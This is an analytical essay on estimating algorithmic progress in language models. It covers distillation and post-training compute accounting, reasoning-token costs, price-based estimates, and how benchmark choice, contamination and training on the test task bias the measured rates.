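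Newer models leave little doubt that small developers' budgets now buy more than they did. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index in August 2026 (Willison, 2026), about twice what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored in July. But a low parameter count doesn't imply low training compute. If this Qwen model is dense and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, its training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only a quarter less than the DeepSeek model took, and it is above the top of both forecast intervals. A smaller model might have matched DeepSeek's old score with much less compute.

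Someone could still check the forecast by running the ten old tests on low-compute models from 2026 whose training compute is known. A scale that links old and new tests would be easier to use. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of 144 for the model on Epoch's capability index, so a researcher could look for the model that has since reached 144 with the least training compute.

### Using a high percentile in place of the extreme

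The expected minimum falls as a sample grows, but a percentile does not. In the example without progress, the cut-off for the cheapest tenth of models would be the same with 50 models as with 500, apart from random error.

Scher fixes the score and looks for the lowest compute, whereas Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fix the compute and estimate the 98th percentile of scores. They use quantile regression. Ordinary least squares penalises a point equally for being above or below the line, but here the penalty is 0.98 times the distance for a model above the line and 0.02 times the distance for a model below it. Because a model above the line is penalised 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, the fitted line has about 2% of models above it. The line is an S-shaped curve that can only rise with compute.

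Zhang and colleagues avoid drawing a line through the best models because it would have to pass through outliers. For example, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scores 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scores 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but they point out that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting or leaked test questions.

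They use about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and results from more than 2,000 models that they tested themselves, with releases up to March 2026. To see whether the boundary moves, they divide the models on the leaderboard's second version into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fit the curve to one period and check how many models from the next period lie above it. If methods had improved, more than 2% would.

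On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of models below the curve stays within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because the share can't exceed 100%, so only a share below 96% would fall outside the range, and at 96% twice as many models lie above the curve as intended. The clear exception is MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, where newer models exceed the old boundary more often, mainly at high compute. IFEval, a test of following instructions, also shifts somewhat.

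Taken literally, a boundary that doesn't move means no catch-up gain, which is hard to reconcile with 16× per year. The leaderboard explains part of the discrepancy, because Zhang and colleagues assign each fine-tuned model the pre-training compute of its base model, and people kept fine-tuning the same bases. Of the early 2025 entries built on the common base models they list, about 90% use bases that were already common in earlier periods. The test therefore mostly measures whether people got better at fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and its contemporaries, and to a much lesser extent whether new base models needed less compute.

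This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' own tests included new model families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the old boundary still holds for these, again except on MATH Level 5. Progress may have been much slower on the other tests than on Scher's index, which included competition mathematics, coding and tool use. Zhang and colleagues also find that fine-tuning and other post-training improve performance a lot on MATH Level 5 and IFEval but little on the other four tests.

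Another of their results suggests that some apparent efficiency gains come from extra compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52% over the full period of their dataset. The boundary at fixed compute was fairly stable over the shorter period they tested. If it was also stable over the full period, small models improved on this test largely because developers trained them on more tokens.

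Quantile regression would need some changes to replace Scher's lines. At most of Scher's levels, 2% of the models is less than one model, so the estimate would again depend on the most extreme one. Using the 10% or 20% of models trained with the least compute would be more practical, but the line would then describe good models instead of the best. A percentile also moves when the mix of models changes. If hundreds of people upload mediocre versions of one base model, the 98th percentile falls although nobody's methods got worse. And a percentile doesn't reflect a truly efficient model until others have matched it, which may take a while for models trained from scratch, because few organisations train them.

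Zhang and colleagues also use the S-shaped relationship to check AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, for contamination. If scores on AIME and on an older test, MATH-500, both follow such curves, one score can be used to predict the other. Models released after the competition could have seen its questions in training, so contamination should make them do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. In a sample of 90 models, the later models do slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of inflated scores but say modest contamination remains possible. This comparison would also miss contamination that raised both scores together.

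## Compute that the training figure leaves out

All the methods so far treat a model's recorded training compute as the total compute needed to reach its score. For many recent models, the record is incomplete even if its numbers are correct. A small model may have been trained on a larger model's outputs, or the developer may have used compute on later stages of training that the figure doesn't cover. Reasoning models also shift part of the compute from training to use, because they write out long working before they answer.

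### Charging a student for its teacher

In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, is used to train a smaller one, called the student. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher supplies a probability for every token that could have come next, so the student learns more from each position. With synthetic data, the teacher generates new text, and the student trains on it like any other text.

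*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (Somala, Ho and Krier, 2025) lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its probabilities. Compute records usually cover only the student's training. Epoch AI's figures, which Scher used for the lines through the models trained with the least compute, also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

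Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates the compute for running the teacher as 2 × teacher parameters × tokens, compared with the usual 6 × student parameters × tokens for training the student. If the teacher processes every token that the student trains on, running it takes more compute than training the student when the teacher has more than three times as many parameters.

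How much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's total is a matter of convention. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives one weight between 0 and 1 to the compute for training the teacher and another to the compute for running it. The training weight is 0 if the teacher already exists, and the running weight is 0 if the teacher's stored outputs can serve many students. Both weights are 1 when a developer trains a teacher for one student, which the paper calls the "worst case scenario".

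Suppose the first model to reach some score has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A year later, a student model with 10 billion parameters reaches the same score after training on 10 trillion tokens, with the first model as its teacher.

| Compute charged to the student | Total FLOP | Apparent gain in a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 6.0 × 10²³ | 17× | 3.0 months |
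| The same, plus running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.8× | 6.2 months |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8× | 8.1 months |
| Its own training and all of the teacher's compute | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | 0.8× | None (compute rose) |

The last row can't exceed 1×, because the student's total includes all the compute the first model used. Counting all of the teacher's compute therefore rules out in advance any gain from distillation, at least when the teacher is also the model that set the level.

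DistilBERT, a smaller 2019 version of Google's language model BERT, is the standard historical example. According to Somala, Ho and Krier, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in compute efficiency about a year after BERT came out. If both comparisons are with the same version of BERT, DistilBERT trained on about 5% as many tokens, and running BERT on those tokens to produce training targets would have added another 1.7% of BERT's training compute. Including that compute reduces the gain to 21-fold, and including all of BERT's training eliminates it. The 21-fold figure still slightly overstates the gain, because training BERT to only 97% of its final performance would also have needed less compute.

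Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes making small models by removing parameters from a larger parent model, Mistral Small 3.1 (pruning), and training the resulting models to match the parent's probabilities. The paper calls this significantly more compute-efficient than training each small model from scratch. It also says the process can be seen as continued training of the parent, which is a good reason to count the parent's compute. Mistral Small 3.1 has 24 billion parameters, so running it while training an 8-billion-parameter child takes as much compute as training the child.

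An experiment in *Small LLMs* (2026) shows the effect of this omission. The researchers trained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion. With one pruning method, the resulting model had a loss of 2.54. A model of the same smaller size trained from scratch reached 2.64 on 50 billion tokens and 2.49 on 250 billion. By interpolation, it would need about 146 billion tokens to match the pruned model. If only the retraining is counted, the pruned model therefore looks almost three times as efficient. But the original model was about twice as large, so training it on 200 billion tokens took about as much compute as training the smaller one on 400 billion. When this is included, the pruned model took about three times as much compute as training from scratch to the same loss.

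Synthetic data can add little or a lot of compute, depending on whether the training of the model that generated it is counted. Somala, Ho and Krier report that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, which they call a relatively extreme case. Including that compute would change phi-4's measured efficiency by a factor of at most 1.3. But GPT-4o generated the data, and by Epoch AI's estimate its training took about 45 times as much compute as phi-4's (14 billion parameters and roughly 10 trillion tokens). Counting all of GPT-4o's training toward phi-4 would be unreasonable, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o for many millions of other users.

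The number of students matters too. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), one teacher's pass over 345,383 questions took about 348 hours on an H100 chip, more than the 281 hours for all 55 student runs together. An average run took five hours. Charging one run for the whole pass would raise its compute about 70-fold, while spreading the pass over all 55 would roughly double it. (These students had already been through pre-training, so the effect on their total compute is far smaller.)

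Researchers who compare training methods often leave out the teacher's compute as well, and some acknowledge this. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16 GPU-hours for its best-prepared student, against 19 and 37 for two alternatives, but excludes the stages that prepare the teacher. These figures are fine for comparing student training but would be a poor basis for claiming that the whole procedure uses less compute.

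In a regression on compute and date, omitting the compute used to train teacher models raises estimated progress in two ways. Distilled models tend to be small, so they flatten the compute slope, as other efficient small models do. They have also become more common. If their share of a sample rises from zero to half in two years, and each looks ten times as efficient as it would with its teacher's compute included, average efficiency appears to grow 1.8× per year from this alone.

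### Whether distilled models belong in the sample

Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from the main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They wanted to measure how capability relates to the compute of the final training run, and a teacher model or a large amount of synthetic data could distort that relationship. Scher kept distilled models and calls the exclusion unprincipled, because in practice any developer trying to catch up can learn from existing models.

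I think both are right about their own question. A developer who wants to match a two-year-old model today doesn't have to train the teacher again, so Scher's figures leave out only the compute used to run it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on the outputs of richer labs' models as one of three main ways for labs with little compute to keep up. For the frontier gain, it is better to exclude distilled models or add their teachers' training compute to their own, because copying an existing model doesn't raise the frontier.

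Developers also can't count on having access to a teacher model. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If governments or companies withheld the strongest models, a catch-up rate estimated from a sample with many distilled models would understate the compute others would need to reach the same level.

Distilled models can't be reliably excluded because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, public information often doesn't show whether a model is distilled. Scher points out that their estimates were similar when distilled models were included. This could mean that distillation matters little, or that the sample meant to exclude distilled models still contained many of them.

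The label "distilled" is vague. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create training data for a small specialised model, uses that model to turn PDFs into clean text, and then trains a new model from scratch on the text. It is unclear whether the final model is distilled from GPT. DeepSeek's models are just as hard to classify. DeepSeek built a version of its reasoning model R1 on the older V2.5, partly distilled V3 from that version, and then built the released R1 on V3.

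This uncertainty affects two pieces of evidence discussed earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Anson Ho compared with GPT-3, may have been trained with a larger teacher model, as a commenter on Scher's post suggested. Distillation into the smaller versions of Llama 3.1 would also explain that family's flat compute slope. Ho and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, Meta did not distil them, but Meta said at the release that it had used the largest model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones.

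Rules for reporting compute differ as well. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) compares two sets of guidelines. The European Commission's draft counts teacher models, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, excludes openly available resources. The paper supports both positions. Together, they would seem to count a closed teacher but not an open one, so two identical student models could have very different compute figures.

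Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest argument that better data drives most of this progress, but notes that some studies try to exclude both and still find very fast progress.

### Post-training compute

Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Somala, Ho and Krier say that Epoch AI includes post-training compute in its figures, but Scher, who uses the figures, says they generally cover only pre-training. These accounts probably differ because developers rarely publish their post-training compute. Ho's essay says there is too little public data even to work out a trend.

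The omitted compute has probably been small for most models. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the sample, with Grok 4 as an exception. Leaving out 10% changes a halving time very little. The share was larger for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

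The bias depends on how fast the omitted share of compute grows, and reasoning training has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, its first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's work on AI software progress, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5 and used less training compute in total than for GPT-4.5. Suppose unrecorded post-training compute grew from zero to match pre-training compute over two years. Recorded compute would then be half the true total by the end, and true progress of 2.1× per year would look like 3×.

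### Should longer answers count as a cost?

Reasoning models improved a lot with little extra training. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. They fit an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, use it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score, and divide that by GPT-4o's actual compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the gain is about 9×. Across several tests and pairs of models, it ranges from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute.

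They regard these numbers as highly uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure that o1 is based on GPT-4o. The curve also reflects other improvements between GPT generations. If those made the curve too steep, the estimate of the extra compute needed to reach o1's score would be too low.

A tenfold step has a large effect on the rate measured over a short sample. Suppose all other progress is 3× per year, and a two-year sample starts with ordinary models and ends with reasoning models. The step multiplies the annual rate by 3.2, so the measured rate becomes 9.5× and the halving time falls from 7.6 months to 3.7. The step can't explain all of Scher's fast rates, though, because the lines at 35 and 40 points start with DeepSeek's R1, which was already a reasoning model, and still fall 26× and 17× per year.

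The models also came to need more compute to run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20 times. Ho and Berg compared its scores with and without extended thinking, and attribute roughly half the gain to training and half to the longer answers. The two halves multiply, so each is a factor of about 3.2. In the two-year example, counting only the training half gives progress of 5.3× per year and a halving time of five months.

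Studies mostly use models' scores without adjusting for the compute spent on reasoning. Scher uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting and adds nothing to the compute figure for the extra tokens. The *Rosetta Stone* scale also includes reasoning models at high settings, and every model that advanced its frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The setting changes a model's score without changing its training compute. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without.

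Rohin Shah argued to Scher that training compute used to be a good proxy for what a capability cost, but no longer is, because reasoning models move some of that cost from training to use. Scher replied that reasoning is a better method, as the transformer was, and that running costs are usually small in absolute terms. He cites a study in which AI-developed cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. For someone with a criminal's budget, whether a model can do the task at all matters much more than whether it needs more tokens.

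Shah agreed about present tasks but thought models were still far from being catastrophically dangerous. Shah expected running costs to matter for tasks at the edge of what is economically useful. I find Shah's view more convincing for anything people want to do at scale, and Scher's answer more convincing for a single dangerous act. Scher's own comparison supports Shah's point about cost. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B but cost more to run on the same tests, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens.

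### Estimates from the price of open models

Another approach ignores training compute and measures the price of reaching a given score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used data from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, so longer answers raise the price. They then regressed the logarithm of this price on the score and the date, and found that the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× per year.

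Part of this comes from competition and part from cheaper chips. To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which any company can host. They then divided by the improvement in hardware. This leaves 3.2× per year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× on a mathematics test (1.4× to 7.9×), or a halving time of about seven months. Their hardware adjustment is slightly too large. In their source, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a 23% fall in cost, but they used a 30% fall. Correcting this gives about 3.5× and 3.6×.

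The choice of models matters much more. The 3.2× estimate comes from models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. This filter removes late models that are expensive for their score but keeps early ones, which makes prices seem to fall faster. With all open-weight models, the estimate for GPQA Diamond is 0.85× per year (0.43× to 1.7×), so the cost rose slightly, if at all. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were aiming at goals such as speed. If so, 3.2× describes the models that were cheapest on this test, and it shares some problems with Scher's lines.

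The estimate also depends on whether price or score is the dependent variable. For all models on GPQA Diamond, before any adjustment for hardware, the price regression gives 3.8× per year. The paper also regresses scores on price and date, and the ratio of those coefficients gives about 15× from nearly the same data. (This assumes base-ten logarithms, the only reading that makes the two sets of coefficients consistent.) Noise in the scores flattens the fitted relationship in the price regression and lowers the estimate of progress, while noise in the prices raises the estimate in the score regression.

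Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the 3× figure for running costs but thinks distillation is the main explanation. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which pass thresholds that used to require a bigger one. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress to include distillation, and suggest that it may help explain why prices fell faster at high scores. Byrnes offers no measurement that separates distillation from other causes, and describes the essay as written quickly by a non-expert. The mechanism is still plausible, and dividing out hardware gains does not remove its effect.

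If Byrnes is right, part of the gain in running costs comes from growing training compute. Developers need that compute to train the largest models before distilling them. They also train small models for much longer than would make the best use of training compute alone, because this makes the models cheaper to use. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. An analyst who multiplies the 3× by the growth in training compute would count some of the same compute twice.

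Tadepalli nevertheless treats 3.2× and the 2.7× from the loss regression as two measurements that agree. Byrnes argues that such figures match by coincidence, since one concerns the cost of training and the other the cost of use. I agree that the match is weak evidence for either figure.

For training, Byrnes thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and a better balance of parameters and data, add up to perhaps 10×. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), engineering (2.5×) and better data (8×). Excluding hardware, the cost halved about every 13 months,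 and excluding data as well, every 23 months. The $73 leaves out the compute that went into selecting nanochat's training data. Hugging Face chose the web pages with a classifier trained on ratings by Llama 3 70B, a model vastly larger than GPT-2.

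## How benchmark choice and contamination move the estimate

The 600-fold fall in cost from GPT-2 to nanochat applies to one set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and other tests could give a very different figure. The measure of performance also affects which models are in the sample, because the regression can't include a model without a score. Some scores rise because developers prepare their models for the test, and the regression counts those gains as progress.

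### Which models each measure leaves out

A test can't distinguish two models if both are guessing or both get nearly everything right. On MMLU, where each question has four options, guessing gives 25%. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that all eight of EleutherAI's Pythia models score about that. The largest took about 170 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so a regression on this family alone would show no effect of compute. Similarly, a test can't distinguish the best models once it is saturated, meaning that they all score close to 100%.

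When a test is nearly saturated, small errors in the score become large errors in compute. Given the compute slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, one standard error on a 1,000-question test is equivalent to a factor of 1.2 in compute at a score of 50% and 1.9 at 98%.

Leaving out models that score no better than guessing has two opposite effects on the estimate of progress. The early models that remain are unusually good for their date, which makes later progress look slower. But the small models that remain are unusually efficient, which flattens the compute slope and makes progress look faster.

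| Measure | Models it tends to leave out |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on old text | Closed models, and most of the benefit of post-training |
| One benchmark | Models that nobody ran on it, or that are too weak or too strong for it |
| Average of several benchmarks | Models without a full set of scores, which are mostly old and weak ones |
| Stitched capability scale | Models with only a few scores, such as small research models |

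Perplexity has the longest record, which is why the loss study could go back to 2012. But calculating it requires the probability of every token in a text, and developers of closed models rarely reveal these. Post-training can also make a model much more useful without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia articles. In addition, old text may be in the training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) avoids this by measuring how well base models compress newly published text, which amounts to measuring their loss on it. New text could still put older models at a disadvantage, because it mentions people and events that don't appear in their training data.

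Researchers also leave out some models that have benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the study's data don't cover the compute used for reasoning. When they put these models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still its main cause.

Some scores in the index that Scher used, especially those for older models, are Artificial Analysis' own estimates instead of test results, and it is unclear how the company made them. Scher therefore repeated the analysis with models from July 2024 onwards, most of which had test results. The median rate was 17× per year and the weighted mean 71×, compared with 16× and 57× in the main analysis, so the estimated scores don't seem to explain the fast rates.

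A scale that combines several benchmarks, like the one in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, needs fewer scores per model because it links models through the tests they share. Ho and colleagues then combine scores on this scale with compute and release dates, as they would any other score. Epoch AI's version requires at least four test scores for each model.

### Two tests and a time horizon

Mertens and colleagues repeated their whole analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 11×, compared with 7.5× on MMLU-Pro. The midpoints of these periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the annual rate was 4.4× on MATH Level 5 and 3.5× on MMLU-Pro, equivalent to halving times of 5.6 and 6.7 months.

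The sample changed along with the test. The MATH regression has 785 models instead of 809, and Mertens and colleagues could add scores for only 11 models from outside the leaderboard, compared with 87 for MMLU-Pro. Those 11 scores come from Epoch AI, which gave the models no worked examples, whereas the leaderboard gave four. So the difference between 7.5× and 11× isn't due only to the change of test, and it is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

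The spread in compute efficiency between models differs much more across benchmarks. On MATH Level 5, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile were 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. A line through the models that used the least compute to reach each score would be especially unreliable on such a test.

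Whitfill and colleagues used a measure that has no maximum score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for various software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is a power of effective compute, which gives

rate of progress = (yearly growth of ln(time horizon)) / slope − yearly growth of ln(compute)

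This is the formula S/b − c with time horizons in place of scores. Their slope is about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Their estimate of 3.5× per year corresponds to a halving time of 6.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 12.5 months.

The growth rates come from all non-Chinese models in METR's data for which Epoch AI has compute estimates. This excludes DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, several of which matched earlier models with much less compute, so the sample is better suited to tracking the leading developers than to measuring catch-up gains. The slope comes from two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from ordinary benchmark scores. The slope therefore depends partly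 on the benchmarks that time horizons were meant to replace.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the slope. If time horizons in the sample doubled every seven months, the published estimate implies that compute grew about 3.9× per year. A slope one fifth lower would then give progress of 6.8× per year instead of 3.5×. Whitfill and colleagues note that their result closely matches the 3× per year from the loss study, but the interval is so wide that the match is weak support for either estimate.

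### Judging old models by new tests

The index behind Scher's estimate gives a lot of weight to recent tests, including agentic ones, in which a model uses tools to complete a task in several steps. Scher notes that almost nobody trained models for agentic tasks in 2023, and that developers could not prepare for tests that did not exist yet.

Suppose an index averages ten tests, two of them agentic. An old model and a new one both score 50 on the other eight, but on the agentic tests the old model scores 5 and the new one 45. The index is then 41 for the old model and 49 for the new one. If the new model also took less compute to train, it starts the trend line for models that reach 45 points, and the old model is left out, even though the two are equally good at everything the old model's developer tried to teach it.

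Weighting the tests equally adds to the problem, because ten points may be much easier to gain on one test than on another. Scher accepts this too, but prefers a plain average because it is easy to interpret and requires fewer assumptions than a stitched scale.

Scher defends using recent tests because people now use AI for different things, largely because models can do more. Judging old models by today's standards is unfair, but Scher doubts that it is worse than judging new models by outdated ones. Current tests are the right choice for estimating how cheaply a developer can match a current model on current tasks.

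This answer is convincing for catch-up gains in the tasks that the index covers, but less so for algorithmic progress in general. When developers first train for tool use, scores on the agentic tests can jump from almost nothing to a respectable level, but this jump can happen only once. If the sample covers only a year or two, the jump produces a very high estimated annual rate.

### Contamination and training for the task

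Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. *Test of Time* (2025) also counts material derived from the questions as contamination. It describes direct checks as extremely difficult because most leading developers don't release their training data. Researchers instead check indirectly, by rewriting the questions to see whether scores fall, or by comparing scores on questions published before and after the model's training data ends.

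Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. By late 2023 some developers, including those of Qwen and OLMo, were adding instructions and answers to their pre-training data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how each mix affected benchmark scores.

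Both practices inflate scores, in the sense that a model does better on the test than on similar work in another form. If they inflated all scores equally, they would change only the constant in the regression. But suppose average inflation grows by i each year, and that at any one date it falls by k when ln(compute) rises by one, so that small models have more of it. With b, r and c as before, the regression gives

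estimated rate = (b × r + i + k × c) / (b − k)

If inflation doesn't depend on compute, k is zero and the estimate is too high by i/b. If small models have more inflation, the compute slope is also too flat, which raises the estimate further. If large models have more, k is negative and the slope is too steep, which lowers the estimate.

### What a few points are worth

The compute slope converts a change in benchmark score into an equivalent multiple of compute. With the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.789, raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to its logit, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.20/0.789), or 1.8.

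| True score | 3 extra points are worth | 5 extra points are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4× compute | 3.9× compute |
| 50% | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 80% | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 90% | 3.1× | 8.9× |

Inflation of this size is plausible. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M (2026) searched online for 513 MMLU questions, flagged 13.8% as contaminated and estimated that contamination raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject. This is a small study by a single researcher, and finding a question online doesn't prove that a model learned it.

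Suppose true progress is 3× per year, a halving time of 7.6 months, and the periods compared are 19.5 months apart. If the later models' scores are inflated by 5 points around a true score of 50%, the regression gives 4.3× per year, a halving time of 5.7 months. Suppose also that compute grows 4× per year and that, of two models from the same date, one with a hundredth of the other's compute has its score inflated by 5 points more. The estimate then rises to 6.5× per year, a halving time of 4.4 months.

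### Giving every model the same preparation

Nobody outside the developers knows how much each model has trained for a test, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models more of this training. If every model gets enough that more would no longer help, earlier differences in training for the test no longer affect how the models compare.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before and after November 2023. Its regression includes a term for compute, which counts only above the level where models start to beat guessing, and a constant for the newer group. At the same compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

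They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and separately on about 600,000 maths problems. This took very little compute compared with pre-training. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the difference between the groups fell to within half a point of zero on both tests. The later results cover the harder tests on Hugging Face's second leaderboard:

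| Test | Newer models' advantage | After the same task training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | Within 0.5 of zero |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | Within 0.5 of zero |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | Within 0.2 of zero |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After the correction, only the advantages on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant. The practice questions matched both tests poorly. For example, MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the advantage fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

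The MMLU-Pro result bears directly on the 7.5× figure from Mertens and colleagues. Around a raw score of 25%, 3.6 points correspond to about 2.3 times the compute on their slope, and 2.4 points to about 1.8 times. On a log scale, this removes about a third of the progress, so the halving time would be 1.5 times as long. This is a rough guide, because the slope comes from a different sample.

Three further experiments support the explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models for the tasks raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original advantage. On ARC and HellaSwag, two older tests, the groups were about equal when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it. When they instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Scoring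 MMLU by answer probability almost eliminated the newer models' advantage. Practice at multiple choice explains this dependence on format more easily than memorised questions do.

One objection is that the fine-tuning may have suited older models better. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, initially got worse and needed a lower learning rate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' advantage on MMLU rose only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

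The near-zero estimate of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate analysis that removes the effect of task training, the standard errors are consistent with a true advantage of up to 1.4 points on MMLU and 6 points on GSM8K, the latter about a third of the original gap.

The correction may also remove some real progress. The maths problems come from two collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, whose makers generated them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fine-tuning on them gives a 2022 model data that nobody had when it was trained, and better data counts as algorithmic progress. Whether to apply the correction depends on the purpose of the estimate. The newer models are better at these tests for the same compute. But the older models could have matched them with a little extra training, so the gain is weak evidence of how much more a large training run can now achieve.

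Some of the progress may also have gone into making models smaller. After the correction, Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took about the same training compute. But training a small model on a very large amount of text uses compute inefficiently. Based on DeepMind's published Chinchilla coefficients, Llama 3 8B should have performed like a model trained with half the effective compute of Llama 2 70B. The match therefore implies roughly a twofold improvement in methods or data.

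The study's sample is also limited. None of the newer models has more than 20 billion parameters, which excludes recent record-setting models. Many of the newer models were also trained on both English and Chinese. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models by language instead of date, the bilingual ones were ahead by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this advantage also vanished after fine-tuning. Some of the apparent progress over time could therefore come from a change in which developers are in the sample.

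The extra training also improves estimates of progress. Among the older models, a straight line in the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Small models that had scored near chance now had scores that reflected what they had learned, so they too helped to estimate the compute slope.

### Fresh questions

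The other remedy is to write new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched GSM8K's number of solution steps and size of answers. People solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so harder questions are unlikely to explain a model's lower score on GSM1k.

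Accuracy fell by up to 8%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests they had memorised some of the questions.

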